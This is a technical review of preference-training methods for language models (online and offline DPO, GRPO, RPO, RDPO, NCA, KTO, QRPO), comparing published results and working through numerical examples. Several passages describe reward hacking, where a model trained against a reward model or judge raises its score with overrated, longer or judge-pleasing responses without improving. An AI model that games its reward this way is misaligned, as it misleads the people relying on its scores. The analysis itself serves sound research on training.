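Training DPO on responses generated during training, rather than beforehand, raised its win rate by 30 percentage points. Online DPO did better than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 and about as well on mathematics, although its loss ignores both how high the two responses' reward scores are and how far apart they are. If training on numerical scores were the main advantage of reinforcement learning, GRPO should have clearly outperformed online DPO.

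The comparison does not hold the preference data fixed, because the reward model scored new responses throughout the online runs. The reward model was also a strong one trained by other developers, so the results do not show how much a team could gain from its own pairs alone. Swamy and colleagues' gain of 10 to 12 points is a better guide to that.

Fresh samples can help because they show what the model does outside the preference pairs. A dataset's coverage is the extent to which it includes the responses a model might write. According to Swamy and colleagues, Song and others proved in 2024 that DPO needs better coverage than online RLHF, because DPO cannot otherwise keep the model close to the reference model. RLHF measures the KL divergence from the reference model on the model's own samples, so the penalty increases wherever the model drifts.

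The four trained models in the earlier table on likelihood displacement all had the same DPO loss, but their probability of the chosen response ranged from 0.5 to 0.005. If the responses outside the pair keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.55 for the first model, 0.09 for the second, 0.18 for the third and 0.32 for the fourth. A penalty based on the model's own samples would therefore distinguish between them.

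Coverage is probably only part of the explanation. Swamy and colleagues note that adding such a penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap with online methods, and that their own online and offline versions used the same form of regularisation. In another experiment, the SFT model wrote all the original responses and GPT-4o labelled them. One online round from the SFT model then did only about as well as offline DPO, because both trained on the same kind of responses. An online round starting from the DPO-trained model still improved results. Fresh samples seem to help most when the model has moved away from its original training data.

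New human judgements of those samples would help further, because they add information that a reward model can only estimate. For this case, Kang proves that if the learner always picks the response with the highest fitted reward, its total expected loss of reward over all rounds stays below a fixed limit, however long training lasts. The proof uses the same assumptions as the earlier result on fixed comparisons. It covers online DPO as well as RLHF, so this advantage does not require an explicit reward model either.

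### Rewarding the best of four poor responses

Zhang and colleagues argued that PPO-style training avoids the problem because a poor response gets a low reward. But a low reward does not necessarily make a response less probable. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. It makes responses that score above the average more probable, even if their scores are low, and those below it less probable. The version described in *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

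| Scores of the four responses | Average | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 2 | −1, −1, 0, +2 | −0.82, −0.82, 0, +1.63 |
| 6, 6, 7, 9 | 7 | −1, −1, 0, +2 | −0.82, −0.82, 0, +1.63 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3.4 | 3.1 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.3 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

A response scored 4 in the first group gets the same push as a response scored 9 in the second. The division in GRPO also removes the size of the gap between scores. The best response in the third group leads by only 0.4 points but gets a slightly stronger push than the best response in the first group, which leads by 2. The weak form of the critics' claim, that training does not distinguish good responses from bad ones, therefore applies to GRPO within each group, even though GRPO uses explicit scores.

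Leaving out the subtraction would not change this on average, because equal pushes on all of a model's own samples cancel out, as in the earlier comparison of online DPO and imitation. The same is true of PPO.

Sampling from the current model does raise the group average as the model improves. Suppose training on the first group improves the model until its four responses to the same prompt are worth 4, 4, 5 and 7. The average is now 5, so a response worth 4 gets −1 instead of +2. With a fixed preference pair in which a 4 beat a 1, DPO would keep pushing the model towards the response worth 4, even after it had learned to write 7s, until the implicit reward gap became large.

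In the earlier example with the missing good response, that response had a probability of 0.5 and the model's average score was 4.6. If the reward model's scores are correct, the poor response scores 1, which is 3.6 points below average, so reinforcement learning lowers its probability, whereas DPO raised it. In a group of four sampled responses, the good response is absent only 6% of the time.

Sampling fresh responses avoids the problem only if the model sometimes writes good responses and the reward model scores them above poor ones. If the good response in this example had a probability of only 1%, 96% of groups would not contain it, and training could still reinforce a poor response that scored above worse ones. If the reward model had learned only from the example's single pair, without generalising, it would score the poor response above the good one, and reinforcement learning would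 make the poor response more likely, as DPO did.

When the reward has a fixed standard, however, such as a program that marks mathematics answers right or wrong, four wrong answers all score 0. Their average is 0, so GRPO gives the model no training signal from them. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO also skipped any prompt for which every answer was wrong. The checker did not rank wrong answers, so neither method could reinforce the least bad of them. This protection came from the checker, not from the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning.

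### The cost of reward-model errors

A reward model can also rank new responses wrongly, a problem that fixed pairs do not have. On UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models put about a quarter of new pairs in the wrong order. In another experiment, reward models they trained on mathematics were right about 50% of the time on chat and code, no better than guessing.

Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, so it tends to find poor ones that the reward model overrates by mistake. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are of this kind and get a very high score. A group of four responses contains at least one of them 4% of the time, and a group of 25 does so 22% of the time. Each time, training makes that kind of response more probable, so later groups contain it more often. A model can therefore also learn to write poor responses in this way, even if people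 never preferred those responses to worse ones.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw signs of this. Their reward model favoured long responses, and responses grew longer during online training. They partly compensated by choosing the final model by its length-adjusted reward. The online DPO model trained only on users' prompts did far better on AlpacaEval 2, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both users' prompts and mathematics prompts, with a program checking the mathematics, raised accuracy to 57.3%.

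Errors also limited Morimura and colleagues' filter. Their reward model overrated some poor chosen responses, which stayed in the data through repeated passes and made up a growing share of it as the filter removed other pairs. A filter is still less exposed to such errors than PPO, because it can only remove existing pairs and never trains the model on a new response.

Shi and colleagues describe when the benefits of a reward model outweigh its drawbacks. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true rewards but the language model cannot represent the ideal solution. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the language model can represent the ideal solution but the reward model cannot represent the true rewards. In experiments with GPT-2 large, RLHF did better when they froze half the language model's layers, and online DPO did better when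 they trained only the last layers of the reward model.

They find the same pattern in older comparisons. RLHF beat DPO when Xu and others (2024) gave it a perfect reward signal, and it could beat DPO when Ivison and others (2024) gave it a good reward model. In Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, DPO beat PPO, but PPO used a small reward model with little training. A perfect reward signal contains information that preference pairs do not, so Xu and others' result shows the value of better scores more than the value of RLHF as a way of using the same pairs.

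Some methods use a reward model without relying on it completely. Haldar and colleagues add a loss on the original preference pairs to a GRPO-like loss on the model's own samples. They report that when a learned reward model guides safety training, this reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better. The fixed pairs then act as a check on the reward model, the reverse of their role in premise 5.

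## Whether giving the scores back to the training method helps

If DPO favours low-quality chosen responses because it ignores judge scores, giving it the scores should fix the problem. The fairest test keeps the prompts and responses fixed and changes only whether training uses the scores. Some methods use the difference between the two responses' scores, while others use each response's absolute score.

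### Asking for a ten

Zhang and colleagues keep the DPO loss and change the training data. Suppose the chosen response in a pair scored 9 and the rejected one scored 6. They make two pairs from this one and add a requested score to each prompt.

| Requested score | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Response scored 9 | Response scored 6 |
| 6 | Response scored 6 | Response scored 9 |

The new labels come from the reward −(g − r)², where g is the requested score and r is the judge's score. When the prompt requests a 6, the response scored 6 earns 0 and the one scored 9 earns −9, so the lower-scored response is now preferred. The request is a line of text before the user's message. After training, the prompt always requests a 10.

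If a model ignored the requested score, the two copies of a pair would push it in opposite directions and cancel out. The model therefore learns how its responses should change with the requested score. If both responses have the same score, the two copies contradict each other exactly and the model learns nothing from the pair.

A pair scored 2 and 1 now makes the response scored 2 more likely only when the prompt requests a 2. In the earlier two-pair dataset, A (score 9) and B (score 1) each beat C (score 0), and ordinary DPO raised B's probability from 10% to 14%. If each requested score has separate logits, only the pair of A and C affects the logits for a requested score of 9. Raising A's logit by 2 and lowering C's by 2 gives A a probability of 97% and cuts B's to 2%.

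This works less well when the good response is missing from the data. In the earlier example of that kind, the only pair had scores of 1 and 0, so no training example requests anything higher. The model's behaviour when asked for a 10 therefore depends on how it generalises. With separate logits for each request, it would behave like the reference model and keep writing the good response half the time. But it might instead extrapolate linearly from the scores it was trained on. If training shifted the two logits by 0.2 in one direction for a request of 0 and by 0.2 in the other for a request of 1, the shift for a request of 10 would be 3.8, and the poor response would have a probability of 90%. Pairs from other prompts, with higher scores, should make this less likely by giving the model examples of high-scoring responses.

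Zhang and colleagues also prove that a version of their method with an added SFT term approaches the best possible model, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. The bound is looser when the data poorly cover the best responses to a request for the top score. This is a drawback because the scarcity of excellent responses is one of the problems the method is meant to solve.

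### Results with and without the scores

The experiment used UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's overall scores from 1 to 10. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SPPO is a version of Gemma-2-9B that had already been preference-trained on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with requested scores | Change in average length, last column against first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
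| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19.65% | 18.76% | 25.99% | +51% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.93% | 21.46% | 31.17% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.79% | 28.67% | 31.20% | −4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.20% | 50.70% | 59.27% | +19% |
| SPPO | 55.60% | 52.75% | 60.97% | +40% |

Training with requested scores beat ordinary DPO for all five models, raising the length-corrected win rate by 2.5 to 9.7 points. Three of the models also wrote much longer responses, and the correction is a statistical estimate, so length may still explain part of their gains. Length can't explain the largest gain, Qwen2's, because that model's responses stayed the same length.

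The method helped much less on tests with known answers. Its average score across six mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks was 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than ordinary DPO's for four models and 0.3 points lower for Mistral.

Ordinary DPO made some of these models worse, as the strong form of the critics' claim predicts. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with a language model as judge, it lowered Qwen2's score from 24.3 to 21.9, Gemma-2's from 42.8 to 35.8 and SPPO's from 47.6 to 40.4. With requested scores, all three ended above their starting points. But those three models wrote shorter responses after ordinary DPO, while Mistral and Llama wrote longer ones and scored higher. The losses may have come from poor chosen responses or from a change in length that has little to do with quality.

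### What the ablations show

Part of the gain comes from the wording of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues added the request for a score of 10 to the prompts of the ordinary DPO version of Qwen2, its win rate rose from 21.46% to 24.44%, which is about 3 of the 9.7 points gained, without any training on scores. The model trained with requested scores had win rates of 31.17%, 28.66% and 25.56% when asked for a 10, an 8 and a 6. It still did better than ordinary DPO when asked for a 6, which should not have happened if the benefit came only from steering the model away from mediocre responses.

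The method doubles the number of training pairs, but the extra pairs are not the main reason it works. Qwen2 still reached 29.56% with requested scores on only half of UltraFeedback, which keeps the number of pairs the same. Gemma-2 reached 53.12%, keeping less of its gain.

The result hardest to reconcile with the critics' argument comes from an experiment that did not use GPT-4's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2 with ordinary DPO, calculated the implicit reward of every response in UltraFeedback, and used these rewards as the requested scores for a fresh run from the original Qwen2. The win rate was 32.61%, slightly higher than with GPT-4's scores, though the Arena-Hard score was lower, at 28.3 against 30.1. DPO had learned the implicit rewards only from which response in each pair was preferred, so using them as scores could not have helped if DPO's weakness were that these labels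 lack information about quality.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO does not fully use the data. That fits the earlier point that a network can learn about gaps from features shared by thousands of pairs. It also suggests that the benefit comes largely from training the model to vary its responses on request, wherever the numbers come from. Zhang and colleagues do not report a control that requests simply a "better" or "worse" response, which would be useful because it would keep the reversed pairs but remove both the gap and the level.

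Other ablations concern good rejected responses. On UltraFeedback's test set, ordinary DPO substantially lowered the log probability of rejected responses that had scored 5 or more, while training with requested scores lowered it only slightly. Leaving out the reversed pairs for high-scoring rejected responses cut Qwen2's win rate from 31.17% to 29.36%, whereas leaving out those for low-scoring ones raised it to 31.81%. Both results support the claim that DPO unlearns good responses. The paper doesn't report a matching measurement for low-scoring chosen responses, or a run that leaves them out. It therefore shows that its method helps, but not that it helps by keeping the model from reinforcing poor chosen responses.

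### Wrong labels or missing scores

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues relates more closely to the complaint about chosen responses. They sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ranked them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. They did this once with PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, and once with ArmoRM, which has 8 billion and is much more accurate. They also tested a version of their method that adds the chosen response's score to the prompt but leaves out the reversed pairs.

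| Reward model | DPO | DPO with chosen scores only | DPO with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 41.76% | 44.72% | 48.20% |
| ArmoRM | 42.32% | 48.73% | |

The reduced version keeps the responses, their order and the number of pairs the same as in ordinary DPO. Stating the chosen response's score in the prompt added 3.0 points with PairRM and 6.4 with ArmoRM. Some of that gain could again come from requesting a 10 at the end, but this is the paper's best evidence that information about chosen responses is useful in itself.

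Zhang and colleagues instead write that in noisy data, good responses may be rejected and poor ones reinforced, and that this does not happen when a strong reward model supplies accurate preferences. That would imply that wrong labels cause the problem. But the critics' argument was about correct labels. A response scored 1 really is better than one scored 0, so an accurate reward model would still mark it as chosen. The explanation also does not account for the 6.4-point gain with ArmoRM, since accurate labels should have left little to fix.

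More detailed scores seem to help further. When the prompt included target values for five of ArmoRM's attributes, including honesty and helpfulness, the same Llama model reached 56.57%, against 53.70% for SimPO on similar data. Five scores describe a response much more fully than its rank does, so the content of the scores probably matters here as well as their format.

### Methods that restore the gap

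A developer can put the scores into the loss instead of adding them to the prompt. Let Δ be the gap between the judge scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and d the gap between their implicit rewards. The DPO loss is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows.

NVIDIA introduced Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), a loss that trains d to match Δ, in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*. Three rounds of RPO produced the final instruction-following model. The 2025 paper *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* describes the change as a move from which response is better to how much better it is. As Viano and colleagues write it, RPO converts both gaps into probabilities, σ(d) and σ(Δ), and minimises the KL divergence between them. For scores of 9 and 8, the loss is lowest at d = 1, so training stops pushing the nearly equal response down once d reaches 1.

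Viano and colleagues propose three losses of their own. Two of them build on the DPO loss:

RDPO loss = −log σ( d − (β/β₁) · Δ )

ML-RDPO loss = −log σ(d) + (Δ − d)² / (2V).

RDPO is DPO with an offset. The smaller the constant β₁, the more RDPO relies on the ratings. With β and β₁ both at 0.1, the offset equals the rating gap. A pair with a gap of 3 then starts with a gradient weight of 0.95, and a pair with a gap of 0.25 starts at 0.56, whereas DPO starts both at 0.5. Like DPO, RDPO never stops widening d, but it gives more weight to pairs with a clear difference in quality. The third loss, RIPO, adds a similar offset to IPO.

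ML-RDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss, equal to the scaled squared difference between the model's implied reward gap, d, and the rating gap. The experiments set V, the variance of the rating errors, to 0.01, which makes the penalty dominate. For a rating gap of 1, the loss is lowest at d = 1.003, so which response was preferred hardly affects the result. Because the two terms are separate, ML-RDPO can also learn from pairs without ratings, and it beat DPO on Mistral-7B when only half of the pairs had ratings.

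Viano and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared them with GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts. In the six comparisons, RDPO came first three times and second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO won two and RPO one. DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only the order of the responses, won none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons but had not rated the training data, so the models were not simply learning to match the preferences of the judge that had.

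Other comparisons are less favourable to using the score gap. Zhang and colleagues ran RPO and got win rates of 20.29% for Qwen2 and 43.14% for Gemma-2, both lower than before training and lower than with DPO. RPO may have been badly tuned, since Viano and colleagues found it difficult to tune. In their own comparison, DPO may have been badly tuned instead. They chose β₁ and V by trying five values of each on one model, but kept β and the learning rate fixed for most methods, including DPO.

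### What "absolute" means in a loss

Some methods set a separate target for each response instead of one for the pair, and papers often call these absolute or pointwise. But a target can be absolute without containing any information about quality. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which Chen, He and others proposed in 2024, has a version for ordinary preference pairs that shows the difference. As Gorbatovski and colleagues write it, the loss is

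−log σ( r̂(y_w) ) − 0.5 · log σ( −r̂(y_w) ) − 0.5 · log σ( −r̂(y_l) ).

The terms for the chosen response are lowest when σ(r̂(y_w)) = 2/3, an implicit reward of log 2. With β = 0.1, the chosen response should therefore become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as probable as under the reference model, if its starting probability is low enough. This target is the same regardless of the response's quality. It prevents likelihood displacement, but it also makes premise 3 true of poor chosen responses, whereas DPO does not guarantee that.

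Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pointwise methods, including NCA and APO-Zero, with four pairwise ones, including DPO. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard with the pairwise methods, and between 13.5% and 17.3% with the pointwise ones. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on Mistral 7B, but the two groups were about equal on a 3-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to move all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't improve the ranking. None of the eight methods used judge scores, so the result isn't evidence against restoring them. It does suggest that giving each response a separate target doesn't help when the target depends only on the response's label.

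NCA can also take rewards as input. Zhang and colleagues compared it with DPO and their own method, starting from Zephyr's SFT model. NCA had a win rate of 11.50% with preference labels and 12.87% with rewards. DPO had 11.60%, and their own method had 16.66%.

KTO, which Ethayarajh and others introduced in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad for each response, so a prompt can have two good responses or two bad ones. Training makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Whether that solves the critics' problem depends on where the labels come from. If someone judges each response separately, KTO can make both responses in a poor pair less likely. If a developer instead labels every chosen response in a preference dataset as good, training still makes the poor chosen responses more likely. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, left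 KTO out of their experiments because earlier work had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO.

### Comparing a response with the model's own

Matrenok and colleagues start from the RLHF solution, which gives every response an exact target for its implicit reward, r(y) − β log Z(x). DPO compares two responses, which cancels both Z(x) and the absolute level of the reward. A method that keeps this level has to calculate Z(x).

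They point out that Z(x) equals the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference model, so it depends only on how that model's rewards are distributed. Estimating this average from samples is impractical because a few very high rewards dominate it. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with a quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If a response scores at least as high as 90% of what the model writes, q is 0.9. Whatever the original scores looked like, the quantiles of the model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average becomes a simple integral:

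Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss is then the squared distance from the target:

QRPO loss = ( q − β log Z − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) )².

With β = 0.1, the threshold β log Z is 0.77. At least at the start, training therefore raises the probability of responses that rank in the top 23% of the model's own responses and lowers the probability of the rest. The loss sets a definite target for each response, so it constrains absolute probabilities, which the DPO loss leaves undetermined. Matrenok and colleagues checked the threshold's effect on a preference dataset where the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With β = 0.1, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less. With β at 0.01 or below, where the threshold is at least 0.95, both became less probable, as the formula predicts.

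QRPO uses a response's quantile among the model's own responses rather than its reward on a fixed scale. A response that scores 2 out of 10 has a high quantile if the model's responses normally score 1. Under the RLHF objective, this comparison determines whether a response should gain probability, and Morimura and colleagues' filter uses a similar one.

### Order, gap and level compared

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, using ArmoRM's scores throughout and the same tuning budget for each method. DPO and SimPO used only the ranking of the responses. REBEL, which Gao and others proposed in 2024, fits the gap in log ratios to the gap in rewards. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the best model from each method. The responses in the Magpie-Air dataset come from a stronger model than the models being trained.

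| Model and dataset | Before training | DPO (order) | SimPO (order) | REBEL (gap) | QRPO (level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

Using the gap between scores did not help REBEL, which was not meaningfully better than DPO in three settings and was clearly worse in the fourth. QRPO beat DPO by 10 points for Llama on UltraFeedback and by 2 to 3 points on Magpie-Air, but did not beat it for Mistral on UltraFeedback. SimPO, which ignores the scores, came within 3 points of QRPO in all four settings, so most of QRPO's lead over DPO did not require using the scores.

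The comparison on UltraFeedback is also a weak test of the critics' claim. Matrenok and colleagues considered the dataset's responses worse than what their models already wrote, and SFT on the chosen responses cut Llama's win rate from 18.1% to 9.8%. But each method could also train on new responses from the model itself, and most methods did best with those. The best DPO models were therefore mostly trained without the poor chosen responses that critics say harm DPO.

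The winning QRPO runs needed very little information about absolute reward levels. On Magpie-Air, they estimated the quantile from one reference model response per prompt, so the estimate was 1 if the dataset response scored at least as high as the reference response and 0 otherwise. On UltraFeedback, three reference responses per prompt were enough.

*Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open multilingual models from Switzerland, describes using QRPO at a larger scale. The developers divided β by the length of the response and used ten reference responses for each of about 453,000 prompts. In their tests, QRPO and DPO did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, but QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter one, so they chose QRPO as their alignment method.

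QRPO's advantage is unlikely to have come from recognising poor chosen responses, because of how the developers selected the data for most prompts. For each ordinary prompt, one response had to score higher than all ten of the model's own responses, and the other lower than about 80% of them. The chosen response therefore always had a quantile of 1, and the rejected one a quantile of about 0.2 or less. The quantiles in such data add little information to the labels, and no chosen response is poor compared with the model's own. The developers also found that results depended only weakly on response quality within a reasonable range.

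### A pair of poor responses under each method

Suppose a model usually answers a prompt well, so a pair of responses with scores of 2 and 1 has quantiles of 0.10 and 0.02 among the model's own responses. A second pair has scores of 9 and 8, with quantiles of 0.98 and 0.90. β is 0.1 throughout, and for KTO we assume that someone has judged each response separately.

| Method | Scores 2 and 1 | Scores 9 and 8 |
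|---|---|---|
| DPO | Widen the gap without limit | Widen the gap without limit |
| RPO | Widen the implicit reward gap to 1 | Widen the implicit reward gap to 1 |
| RDPO | Widen the gap without limit, with a starting weight of 0.73 | Widen the gap without limit, with a starting weight of 0.73 |
| NCA, from labels | Chosen up, rejected down | Chosen up, rejected down |
| KTO | Both down | Both up |
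| QRPO | Multiply probabilities by 0.0012 and 0.0006 | Multiply probabilities by 8.2 and 3.7 |
| Requested scores | Favour each response when the prompt requests its score | Favour each response when the prompt requests its score |

Every gap method has identical entries in the two columns, whatever the choice of β₁, V or target, because it uses only the difference between the scores, and 2 − 1 = 9 − 8. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that their losses cannot use individual ratings and leave methods that can for later work.

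The poor pair affects what the model writes when asked for a 2 or a 1, and the good pair affects what it writes when asked for a 9 or an 8, even though their entries for requested scores look alike. In use, the prompt will request a 10, and only the good pair's scores are close to that.

KTO and QRPO treat the two pairs in opposite ways, which is what critics of DPO want. But Geng and colleagues found that a model can improve by learning what makes a poor response better than a worse one. KTO would lose this information because it would give both responses the same label. QRPO keeps some of it because it lowers the worse response about twice as far as the better one.

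### What the scores cost

Absolute scores can be wrong even when the ranking is right. Suppose a judge gives every poem 2 points too many. The order and the gap within each pair of poems stay correct because the error cancels, but a model trained with requested scores would learn that a poem worth 6 is an 8. QRPO avoids this particular error because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

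Judges also seem to be slightly better at comparing responses than at scoring them. *Apertus* used a model to degrade good responses step by step, then tested whether a judge could recover the known order. The judge did slightly better when it compared two responses than when it scored each from 1 to 9. This is a modest reason to keep the order in the loss even when scores are available, as RDPO and ML-RDPO do.

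Errors in the ratings matter more when the method gives the ratings more weight. Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in 10% and 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs and retrained Llama-3.1-8B. RDPO's performance fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40, which gives the ratings heavy weight, but barely changed with β₁ = 1/10. They prove that with the right β₁, RDPO's guaranteed error is as good as the better of two bounds, one for DPO and one that depends on the accuracy of the ratings. But the right β₁ also depends on that accuracy, which a developer may not know.

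The scale of the scores matters too. Multiplying all ratings by 10 keeps their order but makes RDPO's offset ten times as large, so β₁ has to change with it. Requested scores are less sensitive to scale. Qwen2's win rate was 29.85% with scores from 1 to 5, 31.17% with 1 to 10 and 31.81% with 1 to 100. QRPO removes the scale by using quantiles, but this loses some information, because a response that narrowly beats everything the model writes has the same quantile as one that is far better. The quantiles also go out of date as the model improves, so Matrenok and colleagues recommend refreshing the reference model between rounds of training.

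A model trained on scores may also learn to produce what the judge rates highly. Requesting a 10 means requesting whatever GPT-4 rates a 10, and a model from the same family then decides the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. This may partly explain the longer responses from Mistral, Gemma-2 and SPPO. But scores can also reduce length bias. ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract the preference for long responses. Matrenok and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of their DPO and SimPO models still rose with length, while those of REBEL and QRPO, which used ArmoRM's scores directly, did not. They suspect that turning the scores into preference labels brings the bias back.

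Programming tasks don't need a judge, because the score can be the share of tests that a program passes. On LeetCode problems, Matrenok and colleagues started from a model that passed 20.9% of tests on average. DPO raised this to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and QRPO to 32.7%. Even with scores that measure the goal directly, QRPO, which uses their absolute values, gained 2.5 points more than DPO, which uses only their order.
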